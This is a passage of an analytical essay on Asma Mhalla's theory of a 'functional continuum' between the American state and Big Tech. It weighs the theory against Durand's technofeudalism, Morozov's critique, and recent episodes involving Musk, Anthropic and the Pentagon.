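The European Union is one candidate for holding platforms to account, because it stands outside the American alliance of state and companies. Mhalla calls its platform laws "defensive normative sovereignty", meaning that Europe makes rules because it lacks the technology. In December 2022 she told French deputies that the Digital Services Act (DSA) was necessary but insufficient (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation*, 2022). Platforms carry so much content that they have to moderate it with algorithms, which in her view amounts to automating the state and the courts. She said France already had plenty of law but lacked the people and technical means to apply it, and that its various regulators needed to coordinate.

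Gilles Babinet, then co-president of the French digital council, testified beside her and was blunter about fines. Negotiators had cut the maximum fine from 10 to 6 per cent of turnover late in the process. He said that when regulators fine the large platforms, their share prices rise the same day. He thought companies would only take notice of fines worth several months' revenue.

Larger fines would not remove the political difficulty. The International Bar Association's *Defending democracy* reports that the United States has characterised the European rules as "foreign censorship". Mhalla warned in Momtaz's survey that the threat of commercial coercion could make European regulation ineffective, and she called Europe's institutional defences alarmingly weak. A regulator that fines X may therefore provoke a trade dispute with Washington. The functional continuum benefits the company here,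 because the state gives it protection that it could not provide for itself. Governments could also take Musk's political conduct into account when they award defence and other contracts, as Marietje Schaake of Stanford suggested in the same survey, but this again requires a second supplier.

### Public infrastructure and cognitive freedom

Another heading in the last chapter of *Technopolitique* is "Big Tech: a public infrastructure?" Public infrastructure could mean that the state owns a service, builds an alternative, or leaves the owner in place and imposes duties like those of a water company. Each option gives a different body the power to act, and the heading does not specify which is meant. Utilities usually have to serve every paying customer. That duty would be absurd for a satellite network in a war, where somebody has to refuse the enemy, but it suits a social network better.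 Muñoz wanted the European Union to create alternatives to the existing platforms, and Mhalla praised Arte, the Franco-German public broadcaster, to the deputies as proof that digital media need not be gigantic. Arte is a good broadcaster, but it does not replace a network that people join because everyone else is there.

Mhalla also calls for new rights, the most developed of which is cognitive freedom. In Pirić's account of *Cyberpunk*, this means something like autonomy over one's own critical thinking. The idea has a basis in existing law. Mhalla reminded the deputies that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to inform oneself as well as the freedom to speak, and she argued that recommendation systems distort both by making some content far more visible than the rest. To make cognitive freedom enforceable, a legislature would have to specify whom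 citizens can sue, and courts would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Mhalla does not explain how to do either. In *Technopolitique* she pairs cognitive freedom with "cognitive security", but the two can conflict, because a state that protects its citizens' minds has another reason to watch them. She is aware of the danger, and told the deputies that an attempt to control all content would become censorship.

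Mhalla relies less on the state in *Cyberpunk*. Pirić reports that she treats cognitive freedom as the new front of resistance, journalism, the courts and the universities as democracy's first line of defence, and civil society as the place where change remains possible. This shift makes sense once the government has become part of the problem. She gave Politique Internationale modest advice for individuals, which was to "cool off" and take a few seconds to question a piece of content, its source and its intention. She recommended to the deputies that the whole population, not only the young, be taught history, philosophy and geopolitics, since teenagers are not generally the ones who spread conspiracy theories.

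None of this would have stopped Musk from refusing to extend Starlink to Sevastopol. A sceptical public can vote differently and a court can annul a contract, but both act slowly and only on decisions they know about. By Pirić's account, Mhalla also describes a system that can absorb any resistance and turn it into a product. If that is literally true, civic resistance will fail too. It seems more likely to be an exaggeration, but she still has to explain which kinds of resistance the system cannot absorb, and why a free press or an independent university would be among them.

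## Who commands whom: rival theories, objections and recent evidence

Mhalla's remedies, from contracts to courts, depend on public authorities still having some power over the companies. The French economist Cédric Durand thinks public authorities are losing that power. In *Technoféodalisme* (2020), he argued that digital companies increasingly live off those who depend on them, much as feudal lords lived off peasants who could not leave the land.

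### Durand's lords and Morozov's capitalists

Durand applied the theory to Trump's return in New Left Review's *Fragile Leviathan?*, written a week after the January 2025 inauguration. He writes that Trump is no Louis XIV, because his project is to "empower private interests at the expense of public institutions". His evidence is two executive orders from Trump's first day. One revoked a Biden-era rule that made developers of risky AI systems share their safety-test results with the government. The other created DOGE under Musk and gave it access to every federal agency's unclassified data. Durand argues that within hours, technology entrepreneurs had shielded their most profitable ventures from scrutiny and gained influence over the bureaucracy.

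Durand argues that because the companies monopolise knowledge and data, they come to coordinate how people work, shop and argue, while public institutions grow less able to organise society. Companies traditionally invest to cut costs or meet demand, but in his account technofeudal companies invest to control more of social life, and then charge rent to those who can no longer do without them. He cites the outage of summer 2024, when Microsoft systems failed in airports, hospitals and banks. The outage is good evidence that society depends on these companies but weaker evidence that they command it, since a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused the failure and nobody used it to extract anything.

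In 2022 Mhalla thought American sovereignty was changing form without weakening, so she and Durand clearly disagreed. *Cyberpunk* makes their positions harder to tell apart. The catalogue of the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the French defence ministry's digital library, describes the book's new regime as one where the state withdraws in order to control everything. In Pirić's reading, an "anti-state" entity eventually replaces the minimal state. The state remains in command in the catalogue's description, but Durand could accept most of Pirić's reading.

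Durand concedes a good deal to the other side. Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve blocked Libra, Facebook's planned currency, in 2021. In China, he notes, the companies generally have to fit in with the state's goals. He also thinks the American project has an extremely narrow social base and may provoke resistance from elites as well as the public. The French version of the essay is more dismissive than the English one. *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille* drops the English title's question mark and calls the Leviathan shoddy.

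Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, objects to the word "feudal". In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), he argued that companies such as Google are capitalists of a familiar kind, which invest heavily and compete with one another, and that capitalism has always relied on political power as well as markets. He attacked Durand's theory again in Le Monde diplomatique in August 2025. The philosopher and economist Frédéric Lordon then warned that people who fight a "technofeudal" form of capitalism may forget to fight capitalism itself. In *Réponse à Evgeny Morozov*, Durand defends the notion of technofeudalism as a way to understand capitalism's new forms under Big Tech. He thus accepts that the system is still capitalist, which brings him closer to Morozov than their quarrel suggests.

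The remaining disagreement is over how to interpret investment. A lord who lived off rents had little reason to reinvest, whereas the technology companies spend vast sums on data centres. Durand can reply that the companies are buying control. That may be right, but it is hard for outsiders to check, because the same data centre both meets demand and makes its customers dependent.

### When they fell out

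Three recent episodes allow a rough test of these theories. If Mhalla's reasoning of 2022 is right, the government should win an open conflict with a company through money and law, though at some cost to itself. If Durand is right, the government should give way wherever it depends on the company. Morozov's view suggests a more ordinary pattern, in which companies court whoever holds office and governments punish one firm while buying from its competitors. Mhalla's article predates all three episodes, and she may well interpret them differently.

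Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and attacked Trump's budget bill. On 5 June Trump wrote that ending Musk's subsidies and contracts would be the easiest way to save money. Musk answered that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14 per cent that day, though they later recovered. Trump signed the bill in July. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services.

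Atlantico concludes that Musk failed to impose his politics on the White House and that his fortune did not suffer. Trump had the final say on policy, but neither man had it on the rockets. Each had made a threat he could not carry out without doing himself too much harm, which is a very clear case of codependence.

Musk's fall is weak evidence against Durand's theory, although Durand had put him at the centre of the new regime. Medieval barons also lost favour at court without the other barons losing their land. Durand was writing about a class of companies, and he expected deregulation, tax breaks and government contracts for all of them.

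The dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was a harder test of the state's power because the company had refused its terms. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

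Atlantico reports that the administration kept using the banned models in secret and later forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable ones. Atlantico is a commentary site, so its claim of secret use deserves some caution, and some continued use was open, since Trump's order had given the Pentagon six months to phase the models out. If the report is accurate, the forced withdrawal is the best evidence in any of these episodes that the state has final authority, because it restricted what Anthropic could offer to anyone, while cancelling a contract only ends the government's own purchases.

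Durand could still argue that a government that breaks its own ban must need the product badly. He could add that, according to Atlantico, the affair had only a minor effect on Anthropic's valuation, so the company could withstand losing the state as a customer. OpenAI's quick agreement best fits Morozov's argument, because when one supplier refused, a competitor took the work and the government had less need to give way.

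It is harder to say which outcome would have been good for citizens. If sovereignty belongs to a people, as Mhalla holds, a president does not necessarily defend it by defeating a company. Anthropic's limits would have restrained state surveillance, but no voter had authorised the company to set them.

The Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections by a wide margin. According to *Après avoir courtisé Trump, les patrons de la tech vont devoir rendre des comptes* (Bazoge, 2026), technology executives who had courted Trump were soon preparing their lawyers and rediscovering their affinities with the left. At the inauguration, Durand had bet that these executives' move towards Trump was a historic rupture rather than simple opportunism. Their conduct after the midterms looks a lot like opportunism. It also suggests that they still think elections can hurt them, which they would have little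 reason to think if public authority were already subordinate to them.

So far, however, the executives have only prepared for scrutiny, since the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Its committees can summon executives and demand documents, but a law that Trump vetoes would need two-thirds of both chambers. The midterms have shown what the executives fear, but it is too early to know whether that fear is justified.

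All three episodes are also open conflicts, and this choice of evidence favours the state, which is strongest when it has decided to fight. In Durand's best example, the safety-test rule, no company had to defeat the government, because Trump abolished the rule on his first day. When a government gives up a power voluntarily, it hardly matters who would have won a dispute over it. Mhalla's argument about the last word does not account for this kind of influence, though *Cyberpunk* comes much closer to doing so.

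### How much of this is new

Much of the arrangement is older than Trump's second term. Dario Guarascio, Mario Pianta and other economists describe a "digital-military-industrial complex" and trace its American branch back to the military research that produced the internet. After the attacks of September 2001, the intelligence agencies involved the internet companies more deeply. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year, $600 million contract to provide cloud computing for all 17 American intelligence agencies.

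Coveri and colleagues (2024) measured the growth by compiling the federal procurement contracts awarded to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and separating out the Pentagon's share. The value rose about thirteenfold between 2008 and 2024. The low starting point makes this growth look larger, since Amazon's cloud business was only two years old in 2008. But many military and intelligence contracts are classified, so the true total is probably higher. The count also leaves out SpaceX and Palantir, which matter more to Mhalla's argument than Meta does.

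Pentagon budgets suggest the same. Spending on command, communications, computing and intelligence systems rose from $7.4 billion in 2017 to $12.8 billion in 2023, and was projected to reach $21 billion in 2025. This money pays for the kind of work Big Tech does, though not all of it goes to Big Tech. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion.

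People also move between the two sides, as they did during the Cold War. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined Amazon's board in 2020. Doug Beck went the other way, leaving a vice-presidency at Apple to lead the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. One could make a decent case from this material alone that Mhalla has given a new name to Eisenhower's military-industrial complex.

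The case for novelty rests on where the companies earn their profits. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon grew largely on government orders, while Amazon and Google earn most of their profits from civilian customers, and their federal contracts are small relative to their total revenue. They therefore bargain from a stronger position than the old arms makers did.

If the largest companies hardly need the government's money, Mhalla's claim of codependence holds only if they need something else from it. The economists say they need political protection. Washington can defend them against hostile regulators abroad and spare them higher taxes or stricter antitrust action at home. A threat to cancel contracts should then worry SpaceX much more than Google, while a threat of regulation should worry both.

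Companies have refused government work before. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Google withdrew, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, much as OpenAI stepped in eight years later. In 2024, by contrast, Google fired dozens of employees who opposed Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government. These two cases are consistent with Google becoming more attached to government customers, though they are too few to show a trend.

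The economists are less confident than Mhalla that both sides can grow stronger together. They warn that military orders may pull a company's research away from the civilian market, where much of its everyday innovation takes place. A company that followed the Pentagon too closely might lose the civilian success that made it useful to the military. In the 1980s, Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield known as Star Wars, drew companies into expensive and technically unrealistic projects.

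### Whether the concept can be tested

All of this assumes that terms such as "BigTech" and "functional continuum" are precise enough for claims that use them to be tested. The sociologist Dominique Boullier doubted it when he reviewed *Technopolitique* for the online journal AOC in April 2024. His title compares Mhalla's method to big-game fishing. He complained that the book was thinly researched and written in a hyperbolic style, full of undefined prefixes such as "hyper", "big" and "meta", and he found it inconsistent on economics, technology and international affairs.

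Boullier thinks the danger is real but disagrees with Mhalla about method. In *La domination par l'IA*, Marshall (2026) describes his own later book as an account of the gap between accelerating technology and societies' capacity to understand and regulate it.

Her interview with Politique Internationale gives his complaint some support. In it, she lists "hyper-speed" among the features of a technological shock and says the resulting system has become "dual". The word usually means both civilian and military, but Mhalla extends it to cover public and private, and then the individual and society as a whole. An export-control office can apply the usual meaning by asking whether an army would want a given product, but it could not apply Mhalla's broader one.

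In the magazine LVSL in May 2024, Irénée Régnauld, who publishes the blog *Mais où va le web*, made a different criticism, that Mhalla is reluctant to name the people, companies and governments responsible, which leaves a vague "us" facing a vague "them". This criticism applies better to the book than to the 2022 article, which is about one named man.

The Anthropic dispute strengthens Régnauld's point. One company refused the Pentagon's terms and another accepted them in the same week, so "BigTech" explains little of what happened. "BigState" has the same problem, since the president imposed the ban and a federal judge blocked it. *La sommation technologique* (Régnauld, 2026) opens with the historian Robert Paxton's comparison of fascist regimes to a glue made by mixing a resin with a hardener. Whether or not "fascist" is the right word for Trump's America, this image has an advantage over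 that of a two-headed monster, because it leads readers to ask what each ingredient is and what holds them together.

Mhalla does say who "we" are at the end of *Cyberpunk*. According to a French review circulated by the Italian foundation Astrid, her "us" includes the press, moderates, conservatives, the nostalgic, the abandoned and the tired, and she sets their "living Enlightenment" against the "dark" one of their opponents. Including nearly everybody may be a good way to build a coalition, but it hides the conflicts within it, since a newspaper that depends on traffic from the platforms has somewhat different interests from its readers.

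Mhalla's best defence is that she presents her work as a subjective vision of a large system, not a specialist's study of each contract within it. This fairly answers the charge of thin investigation, because an essayist can leave archival research to others, but not the complaint about definitions. A subjective essay needs definitions at least as much as a treatise does, since its readers have less data to help them work out what the author means.

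Pirić finds similar problems in *Cyberpunk*. "Totalitarianism" remains more a metaphor than a category of analysis, and Mhalla uses "postmodern fascism", "hypermodern fascism" and "neofascism" without a clear criterion for telling them apart. She also treats several distinct movements as one. Neo-reactionaries want to replace democratic institutions with small, privately owned states, accelerationists want to speed up capitalism until the present order breaks, and Trump's own movement insists on an all-powerful nation. Pirić mainly objects to the loss of precision, but it also makes prediction harder. People who want such different things may stop cooperating, and a reader who took them for one movement would not have expected the break between Musk and Trump.

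The functional continuum is also hard to disprove, because SpaceX and the Pentagon count as linked both when they cooperate and when they quarrel but the contracts survive. Mhalla would need to say what could count against the claim. One possible counterexample is a government that replaced SpaceX within a year at a tolerable price. Another is a large technology company that did just as well after losing both its public contracts and its legal protection. Anthropic came some way towards the second in 2026, but this was a weak test because it covered only a few months and Anthropic had a court order in its favour.

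Pirić's last major objection is that Mhalla presents American developments as universal tendencies, although Europe's institutions and history differ enough to need other models. This weakens her claims about technology in general more than her claims about the American state. Mhalla also finds the Chinese model very similar to the American one. But if Durand is right that Chinese companies generally have to follow the state's goals, the two countries have similar technology but differ considerably in who commands whom. Comparing them properly would help establish how much of the continuum comes from the technology and how much from American politics.
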